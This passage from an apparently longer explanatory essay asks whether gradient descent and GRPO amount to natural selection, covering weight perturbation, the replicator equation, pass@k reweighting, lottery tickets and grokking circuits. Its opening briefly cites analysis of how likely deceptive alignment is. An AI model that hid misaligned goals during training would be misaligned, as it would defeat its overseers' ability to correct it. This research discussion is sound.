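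All of these studies also tested networks only on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Two networks that are equally accurate on such examples could still behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which matter most for predictions about a model's motives. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* therefore considers high and low path dependence as separate scenarios.

Guess and check can improve a language model once gradient descent has trained it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often this improved their scores on reasoning tasks. It did so more often for larger models. The changes that helped most with one task tended to lower scores on others. They then generated up to 5,000 changed models, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched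 or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation, although PPO and GRPO had only one attempt per question in some comparisons.

The effect also appears in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without prior training, small random changes to the weights did almost nothing. After training on several kinds of curve, some of the changed networks continued a straight line much better than the original did. After training on straight lines alone, the network had little room to improve. Guessing thus worked where gradient descent had already brought the network close to many useful functions. There is still no realistic chance of finding a language model by guessing from scratch.

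It is less certain that good models are so common around the trained weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. They added a fixed random number to the model's score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, drew many such sets of numbers, kept the best sets and took a vote among the resulting answers. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. Much of the improvement may therefore come from varied answers, selection and voting. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out many better models nearby, but the gains alone can't establish that they exist.

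Random search also finds some behaviours much more easily than others. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), it found versions that were better at grade-school mathematics for 12 of 18 models, but no improved version of any model for the three behaviours that appear only within the narrowest regions of weights. The failure of random changes to produce a behaviour is weak evidence that further training won't produce it, because gradient descent can follow a slope into a region that random guesses almost always miss.

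## A language model rewarded for some of its sampled answers

Evolution strategies and random search generate alternatives by altering a model's weights. GRPO, which they were compared with, generates them by asking one model the same question several times. The answers differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. It therefore involves competing answers, a test that compares them, and changes in how likely each answer is, although it also follows a gradient. This makes GRPO the hardest case for the view that gradient descent involves no selection.

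### From a group of answers to a change in the weights

GRPO is a policy gradient method, which means that it estimates how to change the weights so that the average reward rises. The model first writes a group of answers to one question, perhaps eight of them. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The computer turns each reward $r_i$ into a score by subtracting the group's average $\bar r$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation $s$:

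$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Then it changes the weights. With $G$ answers in the group, and leaving out some refinements, the step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\text{answer}_i)$$

Each gradient in the sum is the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of that answer's probability. A positive score moves the weights in that direction, and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction. The model writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and every token in the answer gets the same score, so a false start that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the correction. After one or a few updates to the weights, the computer discards the answers and samples new ones from the changed model.

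Suppose a question has only three possible answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first is wrong, and the other two are different correct solutions. In a typical group of ten, three answers are right and the average reward is 0.3. Subtracting this average from each reward gives −0.3 for a wrong answer and 0.7 for a right one. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.46, gives final scores of about −0.65 and 1.53.

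If the reward were a number of offspring, an answer's relative fitness would be its reward divided by the average reward of 0.3, which is 0 for a wrong answer and 3.33 for a right one. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 0.3 gives −0.3 and 0.7 again, so GRPO's score before the division by $s$ is relative fitness, shifted and rescaled. A right answer scores less when most of the others are also right. If all ten answers are wrong, every score is zero and the weights don't change, just as a population doesn't evolve by selection if all its members are equally fit.

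Dividing by the spread of rewards weakens the resemblance. If only one answer in 100 is right, the spread is so small that the right answer scores about 10. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that the division can distort what a model learns when chance affects the rewards. They trained a model to predict how likely an experiment was to have a certain result, and rewarded it for how well the prediction fitted the actual result. The predictions missed the true frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with ordinary GRPO, and by about 4 without the division.

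### Rare good answers fall behind

The replicator equation describes how the share $p_i$ of each type changes in a population that evolves by selection alone:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The rates for the three answers are $0.7\times(-0.3) = -0.21$, $0.2\times 0.7 = 0.14$ and $0.1\times 0.7 = 0.07$. The two correct answers grow by the same proportion, so one stays twice as common as the other.

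A policy gradient gives something else. A network doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a number $y_i$ for each option, called a logit, and an operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{y_i}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$. Suppose training can adjust the three logits separately. On average, the gradient moves each logit at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, and the factor $p_i$ is there because a rare answer seldom turns up in the sample. When the softmax converts these movements into probabilities, a second factor of $p_i$ comes in. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the result, which in the notation used here is

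$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i(r_i-\bar r)-\sum_j p_j^2\,(r_j-\bar r)\Big)$$

The sum is −0.112 here. For the second answer, the rate is therefore $0.2\times(0.14+0.112)$, or about 0.050.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Replicator rate | Relative to its share | Policy-gradient rate | Relative to its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0 | −0.21 | −30% | −0.069 | −10% |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 | 70% | 0.050 | 25% |
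| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.07 | 70% | 0.018 | 18% |

The overall speed depends on the learning rate and doesn't matter much. More importantly, the rarer correct answer now grows by a smaller proportion than the more common one, although it is just as good. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that this continues for as long as training does, so the answer that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead.

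Under their formulas, by the time the wrong answer has dropped to 1%, the second answer has a probability of about 92% and the third about 7%, so a ratio of 2 to 1 has become 14 to 1. Under the replicator equation, they would have 66% and 33%. A biologist who saw such a ratio would probably conclude that the second type was fitter, but the second answer's only advantage was a higher starting probability.

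### Natural gradient

Hennes and colleagues were interested in this because the best move changes in some games. In one example, the learner wins by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. When the opponent switches, the learner has already made tails very unlikely, and the factor $p_i$ makes that probability slow to rise again. With a third, useless option added, the learner's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while those of a method that follows the replicator equation stayed constant.

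The remedy is a natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. An ordinary gradient treats a change of 0.1 in any logit as equally large. Moving the logit of a rare answer hardly changes the probabilities, so the natural gradient moves it further, which exactly cancels the extra factor of $p_i$. The logits then move at the rates −0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, and the probabilities at −0.21, 0.14 and 0.07, as in the replicator equation. In Frank's force-metric-bias law, the force is the same and only the metric $\mathbf{M}$ has changed.

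Hennes and colleagues apply this correction only at the softmax and use ordinary gradients for the rest of the network, which means changing one line of the program. When the learner sees only the options it samples, an option with a probability of 0.1 turns up a tenth of the time, so each appearance has to count ten times as much. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this makes the corrected updates noisier.

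A language model has one set of weights rather than a separate logit for each complete answer, so it may be unable to produce the exact shares that the replicator equation gives. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) proved in *Conjugate Natural Selection* that a natural gradient on the weights comes as close to the replicator equation as the weights allow. They compare this to travelling from Rome to Chicago. The straight line runs through the Earth, so the best a traveller on the surface can do is set off in the direction closest to that line.

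So natural selection corresponds to a form of gradient descent, but not the form engineers normally use on language models. A full natural gradient takes too much computation for a large network, and GRPO usually runs with a variant of Adam.

### One answer's reward changes other answers

How many offspring a beetle has doesn't directly affect another beetle's horns. A language model's answers are less independent because they all come from the same weights. Raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of answers the model never sampled and of its answers to other questions.

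This effect is easy to see in a small language model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained on 1,500 transcripts in two styles. In one style, each response begins with "I am Alice", and questions labelled A get correct answers while questions labelled B get refusals. In the other, each response begins with "I am Bob" and the pattern is reversed. The same questions appeared under both labels. After this training, the model used each name about half the time.

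They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. This stage included no questions labelled B, so refusing them never earned a reward. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

The refusals spread along with the behavior that was rewarded, as a DDT-resistant fly's other genes spread along with its resistance gene, even though the method adjusts each weight separately. The researchers had deliberately tied the refusals to the name, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The effect does not seem to depend on the model, since it also occurred in three others, one with 27 billion parameters.

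### Better odds on old answers

Under the replicator equation, a type whose share is zero stays at zero. Raab and colleagues note that biologists therefore often add a term for mutation. If GRPO closely resembles selection, it should make some of a model's existing answers more common without creating new ones. Jerne's question about antibodies, whether the successful form already existed, then applies to answers too.

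Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ tries. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

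Both can happen at once if training concentrates success on fewer problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its tries and another in 2%. Its pass@1 is 6%, but in 256 tries it will almost certainly solve both. If training moves these rates to 60% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 drops to 50%.

Lucky guesses can't explain much of the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the original model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. For the two competition problems they also checked, the original model was already quite likely to give the trained model's answers.

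The bias towards common answers can't by itself make pass@k fall. In the three-answer example, the third answer becomes less likely relative to the second, but the chance of a correct answer still rises. For pass@k to fall, training on one problem must affect the model's answers to another. Plausibly, an approach that works on most training problems displaces a rarer approach that a few problems require, because the same weights produce both.

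Yue and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of tries. Immunologists of Jerne's time would have called this instruction, since the successful form came from outside. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes combining instruction with reinforcement learning. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models.

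### New answers from old steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends the view that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, that probability becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but a solution that almost never appeared is now fairly common.

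To test this, they invented four systems of algebra, so that the problems could not have been in the models' earlier training data. They used GRPO to train models on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 tries before GRPO training, 22.6% became solvable, which they defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%.

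This is impressive because the training had included no problem with more than one operation. How new the ability is depends on how many tries the model gets. A model with a 0.24% chance of success has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it should succeed about five times in 2,000 tries. Wang and colleagues count such a model as lacking the ability, while Yue and colleagues would probably say that it had the ability. Softmax gives every possible text some probability, so neither side can point to an answer whose probability was zero.

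Neander's argument that cumulative selection helps create complex traits applies here too, with reliable steps in place of common mutations.

Despite the gains, some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had already mastered, though the Qwen models mostly did not. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to a method that maximises the average reward and therefore does not protect individual skills.

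Three studies from October 2026 look more closely at what changes, and all find mostly reweighting. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the original's. Substitutions at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain. The mixed text was also more varied than the trained model's. On competition problems, the trained model averaged 3.2 distinct openings in 16 answers, compared with 15.6 for the original. In 256 tries, the mixture solved more problems than the trained model.

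Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics problems with a fixed length limit. Part of the improvement came from finishing within the limit, and the original models closed most of that gap when allowed more length. Another part came from being right more often. The trained models rarely solved a problem that their originals had failed eight times. Yang also examined physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and checked a sample of the steps that seemed new. Nine out of ten also appeared in the original model's answers.

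*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured coverage as success within 1,024 tries and found that training can raise or lower it, depending on the data, the test and the original model. Its explanation is that training changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies. A strategy that rarely works on the training problems may be the only one that works on some test problem, and a small change in how often the model uses it then makes a large difference.

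The evidence therefore favours reweighting, provided that we count steps and strategies as well as whole answers. But much of it comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model past its original limits. In a long run, each round samples from the model that the previous round produced, so an answer that was very rare at the start may become common enough to be rewarded later.

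### EVOL-RL

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison with evolution to guide the design of training on problems for which no correct answers are available. An earlier method, TTRL, rewards the model's answers that match its most common answer to a problem. This works if the most common answer is usually right, but in the three-answer example it would reward the wrong one.

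Even when the vote picks the right answer, each round of training makes the next vote more one-sided. Zhou and colleagues used TTRL to train a four-billion-parameter model on AIME24, the 2024 problems from an American mathematics competition, and tested it on the same problems. It solved 16.7% of them in one try and 16.7% in 16 tries, so extra tries no longer helped.

Their own method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote for selection and adds a reward for variation. Majority answers get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and minority answers get one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, answers whose reasoning differs more from the others get higher rewards. The computer measures this difference by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Even a very unusual minority answer therefore gets a lower reward than any majority answer. EVOL-RL also includes a term that discourages the model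 from becoming too certain of each token, and a looser limit on how much the probability of a successful rare token can rise in one update.

These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model after training on AIME24. The 2025 problems were new to it.

| Training | AIME24, one try | AIME24, 16 tries | AIME25, one try | AIME25, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
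| TTRL | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points with one try per problem and 11.8 points with 16. It is less clear that the novelty reward caused this gain. When Zhou and colleagues removed only that reward in the AIME24 experiment, the model still solved 37.4% of the 2025 problems in 16 tries. Without the term that discourages certainty, it solved 27.8%, fewer than before training. But when they trained on a larger set of 500 problems, removing the novelty reward did much more harm, lowering the AIME24 score in 16 tries from 43.2% to 27.0%.

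The novelty reward is a second kind of selection, so calling it "variation" is also a little misleading. Mutation supplies new types without regard to their value, whereas this reward favours reasoning because it is unusual, much as natural selection favours the rarer sex. The term that penalises certainty is closer to mutation, since it spreads probability over more tokens whether or not they help.

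### Fixed texts and changing weights

The Price equation gives two correct accounts of a GRPO step, depending on what counts as the population. If the population is the possible answers to one question, its members are texts, which don't change, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole rise in average reward. If the population is the network, the whole step is transmission, as in plain gradient descent.

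Fitting the first account is not enough to make a process selection. Training a model on a textbook also shifts the probabilities of fixed texts, and the equation would put that change in the selection term too. GRPO differs because the model produces the rival answers, a test compares them, and the result determines which become more likely. The losing answers are real text that anyone could read before the computer deletes them, unlike the rival steps in plain gradient descent, which are imaginary.

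Selection therefore literally describes what happens to the sampled answers to a question. It correctly predicts that training can't begin on a problem the model never solves, unless progress on other problems helps, and that the variety of answers tends to shrink unless something maintains it. The replicator equation is less reliable for the details, because ordinary policy gradients favour common answers more than their rewards justify.

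Selection does not describe what happens to the weights. Each update alters the weights of the model that wrote the answers, as any other gradient step would, and no rival set of weights is discarded. Patterns of behaviour, such as the Alice and Bob styles, lie between the answers and the weights. Barzdukas and colleagues could say that training selected Alice, because they had built two separate patterns into the model and could count how often each appeared. In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether behaviour divides into separate patterns like these, or whether rewarding one part of a pattern would leave the rest unchanged.

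## Circuits that grow or fade inside one network

A single network has no other networks to compete with, but groups of its weights do separate jobs, so the population that selection needs may be inside the network. On this view, which also came up in the forum dispute about candidates, a random starting network already contains many rough circuits, and training strengthens the useful ones while the others fade. How far this is right depends on how much of a finished circuit exists before training starts.

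### Connections that never change

In the clearest case, the weights stay at their random starting values for good. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every connection in a network a second number, a score, and trained only the scores. In each layer, the connections with the highest scores are active, usually the top 30% to 70%, and the others count as zero. The rule for changing a score is

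$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,Z\,w$$

Here $w$ is the connection's fixed weight, $Z$ is the signal it carries, $I$ is the total input to the unit it leads to, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A connection's score rises if it pushes that unit's input in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a unit has two incoming connections, each carrying a signal of 1, and only one can be active. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and their scores are 0.30 and 0.34. The second connection has the higher score, so it is active and the unit's input is −0.5. If the slope of the loss with respect to this input is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one update changes the scores to 0.35 and 0.29. The first connection then replaces the second, the input rises to 0.5, and the loss falls.

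On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories, the method reached 73.3% accuracy using 20.6 million of the 69 million connections in a network called Wide ResNet-50. ResNet-34, an ordinary trained network about the size of the selected part, had the same accuracy. Training all the weights of Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%, so choosing connections was not a full substitute for changing their weights. On the easier CIFAR-10 photographs, the best choice of connections in a wide enough random network did as well as training the whole network.

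Accuracy also rose when Ramanujan and colleagues added candidate connections by widening the network while keeping the same number active. It was highest when between 30% and 70% of the connections were active. They explain this by the number of possible subsets, which is largest when half the connections are kept.

This passes Jerne's test for selection, because every connection in the final network existed, with its final weight, before the network saw a photograph. If the population is the set of active connections and the trait is their weight, the Price equation puts all of the change in the selection term. The process still differs from the DDT case in two ways. First, the slope estimates whether the network does better with or without each connection, so nobody runs both versions to compare them. Second, unlike the sensitive flies, which died, inactive connections can become active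 again because training keeps updating their scores.

Theorists have since proved that large random networks of several kinds contain good subnetworks, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) studies the same question for attention, a central component of language models. These proofs don't show that ordinary training works by finding those subnetworks, because ordinary training changes the weights.

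### Lottery tickets

An earlier and more famous experiment did change the weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their random starting values, and trained the smaller network. They repeated the cycle to shrink the network further. One network for recognising handwritten digits had 266,000 weights. With 21% of them left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network, and with 3.6% left, it performed about as well as the full one.

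Both the choice of connections and their starting values mattered. When Frankle and Carbin gave the 21% network new random values, it took about two and a half times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called a subnetwork with lucky starting values a winning ticket. They proposed, as an "untested conjecture", that SGD finds and trains a subset of well-initialised weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets.

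A winning ticket is much less than a finished circuit. According to Ramanujan and colleagues, a later team found that winning tickets do better than chance before any training but get most of their ability from training. In Sober's classroom, this would be like admitting children who will learn to read quickly and then teaching them. The researchers also did the sorting themselves, by deleting weights after training and using the trained network to decide which ones to delete. An ordinary training run deletes no weights.

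*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that winning tickets exist in a broad range of networks but have little practical use, because the original method for finding one requires training the full network first. It quotes Frankle as saying he no longer thinks people should work on them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) is more cautious about how general the phenomenon is, describing the evidence as substantial but not universal and as sensitive to the network's architecture. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) is subtitled "Sign Is All We Need to Win the Lottery". If the signs of the weights are what matters, a ticket contributes a pattern of signs, and training has to supply the rest.

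So the hypothesis has held up reasonably well as a claim about which small networks can be trained. The pruning experiments don't establish the further conjecture about what SGD does in the full network.

### Adding around a clock

Testing whether circuits compete during ordinary training requires a network whose circuits are known. The best-studied example is a small network that learns modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, to add on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

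The network soon memorised the training pairs, getting every one right but failing on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all of the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ goes to the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

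$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 when the right one scores 1, so mistakes are easy. The network added up the scores from five frequencies, and these rarely agree on the same wrong answer. Removing any of the five made it much worse, while removing all the other frequencies made it slightly better.

Knowing this, the team could follow the circuit before it had any visible effect. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy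 on new pairs rose sharply. The jump was therefore the end of a long, gradual shift from memorised answers to the circuit.

### Cheap and expensive circuits

During this shift, the two circuits gave the same answers to the training pairs, so their behaviour in training can't explain why one replaced the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by weight decay, the constant pull of every weight towards zero. In their account, training minimises

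$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, the second term is a charge for the sum of the squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavy the charge is. A circuit is efficient if it can give confident answers with small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first. It can then reduce the total further by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorised one.

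Memorising should take more squared weight as the number of examples grows, because each new pair needs storing, while the clock method should not. Suppose memorising needs 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the clock method needs 100 units in all. With 3,000 examples, memorising needs 300 units, more than the clock method. With 500 examples, it needs only 50. The two methods need the same amount at 1,000 examples. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the penalty on both, so it doesn't move this crossover.

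Varma and colleagues tested predictions derived from this reasoning. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. Unlike networks that used the general method, these networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew. The team also took networks that had learned from all the pairs and continued to train them on only a subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

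Near the critical size, the theory allowed for networks that end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy, though it didn't require them. At least 6 of 200 training runs ended this way.

These results are impressive evidence for the idea of competing circuits, without which few people would have thought to look for ungrokking. But ungrokking is hard to reconcile with literal selection. A network that has learned from every pair doesn't need a memorised list for one particular small subset and probably doesn't contain one, yet gradient descent on that subset can build it. By contrast, a population of beetles that had lost its short-horned type would need a new mutation to get it back.

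### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their explanation, which is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suspect that some other effect of gradient descent then favours efficient circuits in the same way. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that Kumar and colleagues had produced grokking on modular addition without weight decay, and that the weights grew while the network shifted to generalising. This doesn't fit an explanation in which a circuit that needs smaller weights replaces one that needs larger weights.

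*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives another explanation of what weight decay does. Like the LeNets, a network that already answers every training pair correctly can keep reducing its loss just by scaling up its weights. If this goes on long enough, rounding errors in the computer can stop learning altogether. Weight decay limits this growth, so it may help mainly by letting learning continue.

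Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, say that their experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay. They trained a teacher network on a clock with 113 hours, then used its output probabilities to help train a student on one with 107. The student generalised from only 20% of the pairs, without weight decay and with growing weights. Without the teacher, it failed to generalise from that much data even after 30,000 steps. But the teacher's outputs contain information about the general method, so they may have helped the generalising circuit form. Networks with neither a teacher nor weight decay did not grok within 15,000 steps, even with 30% of the pairs. The experiment shows that a network can generalise without weight decay, but it does not settle whether the efficiency account is right for networks that have weight decay and learn without a teacher.

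A third team removed weight decay after a network had grokked a different task. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by only 0.009, and concludes that weight decay compresses the solution but doesn't produce generalisation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the network had generalised before the team removed weight decay. Another recent study, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), found that weight decay matters a good deal, and that the effects of network depth are consistent with competition between a generalising and a memorising circuit.

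The efficiency account therefore probably describes part of what happens under weight decay, where its predictions came true, but networks don't always drop the less efficient of two circuits.

### A race between frequencies

A network could build the clock circuit from many different frequencies, but it ends up using only a few. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. In the networks it studied, three to five frequencies survived and the others shrank almost to nothing. Frequencies that were strong in the random starting weights were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate. More frequencies survived when the network had more numbers to represent each input.

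Ding and colleagues also report two results that limit the comparison. A network reduced to one frequency couldn't do the task, while one with three could do it almost perfectly, so the surviving frequencies depend on each other. In another experiment, they made two frequencies strong and set all the others close to zero, but training sometimes revived one of the weak frequencies.

He, Wang and colleagues proved why starting strength matters so much in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). They studied a simpler network on a clock with 23 hours, where each unit starts with a random mixture of 11 frequencies and ends with one. Each frequency in a unit has a size and a phase (where its wave begins) in the incoming weights, and another size and phase in the outgoing weights. The frequency that remains is the one that started large, with its two phases close to the right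 relation.

In the early stage that He and colleagues analyse, each frequency grows independently of the others, although they call the process competition. Each unit in their simplified network squares its input, so a frequency with well-matched phases grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size. Suppose two such frequencies start at sizes 1 and 0.9, and each grows at a rate equal to its size squared. When the first reaches 100, the second is only at 8.3. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit types would have kept their ratio of 10 to 9, so the effect of a head start here can be mistaken for higher fitness, as it can with the common answers in GRPO.

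Frequencies that grow independently can still undergo selection in the Price equation's sense. They also change as they grow, and the equation can separate the two effects. Suppose two frequencies start with equal shares of a unit's weights, and let the trait be how well each one's phases match, with 1 as a perfect match. The matches start at 0.8 and 0.4. Later, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the matches have improved to 0.9 and 0.6. The average match, weighted by share, has risen from 0.60 to 0.81. The selection term is $0.2\times0.8-0.2\times0.4=0.08$, and the transmission term is $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.2=0.13$.

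These numbers are invented, but He and colleagues found both effects. Better-matched frequencies grow faster, and the phases of every frequency move towards a match. So gradient descent both sorts and alters the frequencies inside a single unit at the same time.

The number of units a circuit uses depends on details of the training method that have nothing to do with addition. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 units in the first hidden layer. With Adam and a common form of weight decay, the circuit used the equivalent of 154 units, and about 84 were nearly idle. Rescaling the gradients so that every unit received a learning signal of the same size spread the circuit over the equivalent of 254 units. It still added by the same method and was only about two percentage points less accurate.

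According to Sager and colleagues, a unit stays in use if its learning signal is strong enough compared with forces such as weight decay that act on it regardless of the task. The idle units were therefore not useless for addition, and they could still be used for other tasks. A network with many of them later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using them.

### Reproduction or retention

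Whether any of this counts as selection depends partly on how selection is defined. Godfrey-Smith (2009) argues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that reproduction is "at the center of Darwinism", because we have to know which individual is the parent of which to speak of heredity and fitness. The philosopher David Hull also included replication in his definition of selection. By this standard, no circuit described here undergoes selection, because none has offspring.

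In the early stage that He and colleagues analyse, each unit arrives at its frequency independently, from its own starting weights. Two units with the same frequency are therefore not copies of each other, so a frequency can spread to more units at this stage without reproducing.

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, defends a weaker requirement. On this view, a trait gets its function from an activity that helped its bearer either reproduce more or last longer than others in a population, so "differential retention is enough". The main example is the synapse, a connection between two brain cells. Synapses don't have offspring in any obvious sense, but brain cells continually form new contacts and keep only a fraction of them, depending on how they respond to activity caused by experience (Orenstein, *How brain cells pick which connections to keep*). Edelman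 (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, had earlier built a theory of the brain on variation and selection among groups of cells within one individual.

The Price equation can't settle the disagreement. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that the link the equation requires between earlier and later individuals is usually reproduction but can also be persistence.

Retention alone seems too easy a test, since hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones and so would pass it. Garson's definition also requires a population, and a natural reading is that its members must affect each other's chances, which pebbles mostly don't. It therefore matters whether circuits are separate things that last, whether they compete for something limited, and whether training rebuilds them as they grow.

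| Candidates | Separate things before training? | What limits them | Does training change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections with fixed weights | Yes | The number of active places in a layer | No |
| Winning tickets | Only once someone has pruned the network | How many weights the researchers keep | Yes |
| Frequencies in one unit | Yes, but they share the same weights | Little at first, later weight decay | Yes, their phases shift |
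| Memorising and generalising circuits | No | Weight decay, and how much loss is left to remove | Yes, training builds them |

Fixed connections easily meet Garson's standard and are the closest match to synapses. They last, they compete for a fixed number of places, and the ones that stay do so because of their effect on the output. Winning tickets meet the standard only if the researchers' pruning counts as part of the process.

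Frequencies are a mixed case. Researchers can list them before training and follow each one from start to finish, which they can't do for most circuits. But each weight is a sum of contributions from all the frequencies, so the frequencies are not separate individuals like the organisms in a population. Part of what makes the winning frequency useful also develops after the competition has begun.

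The two circuits in grokking look most like rivals but fit the standard least well. The memorising circuit can't exist at the start, because it depends on which examples the network is given. At that point, the general method exists only as weak frequencies with mismatched phases. "Growth" and "replacement" describe these changes better than "retention".

Gradient descent therefore literally selects among circuits in the starting network when the weights can't change, but this description becomes less accurate the more they change. In ordinary training, differences between starting networks affect which circuit develops, so two networks can end up with different frequencies. This path dependence doesn't mean that the finished circuit already existed in the starting network.

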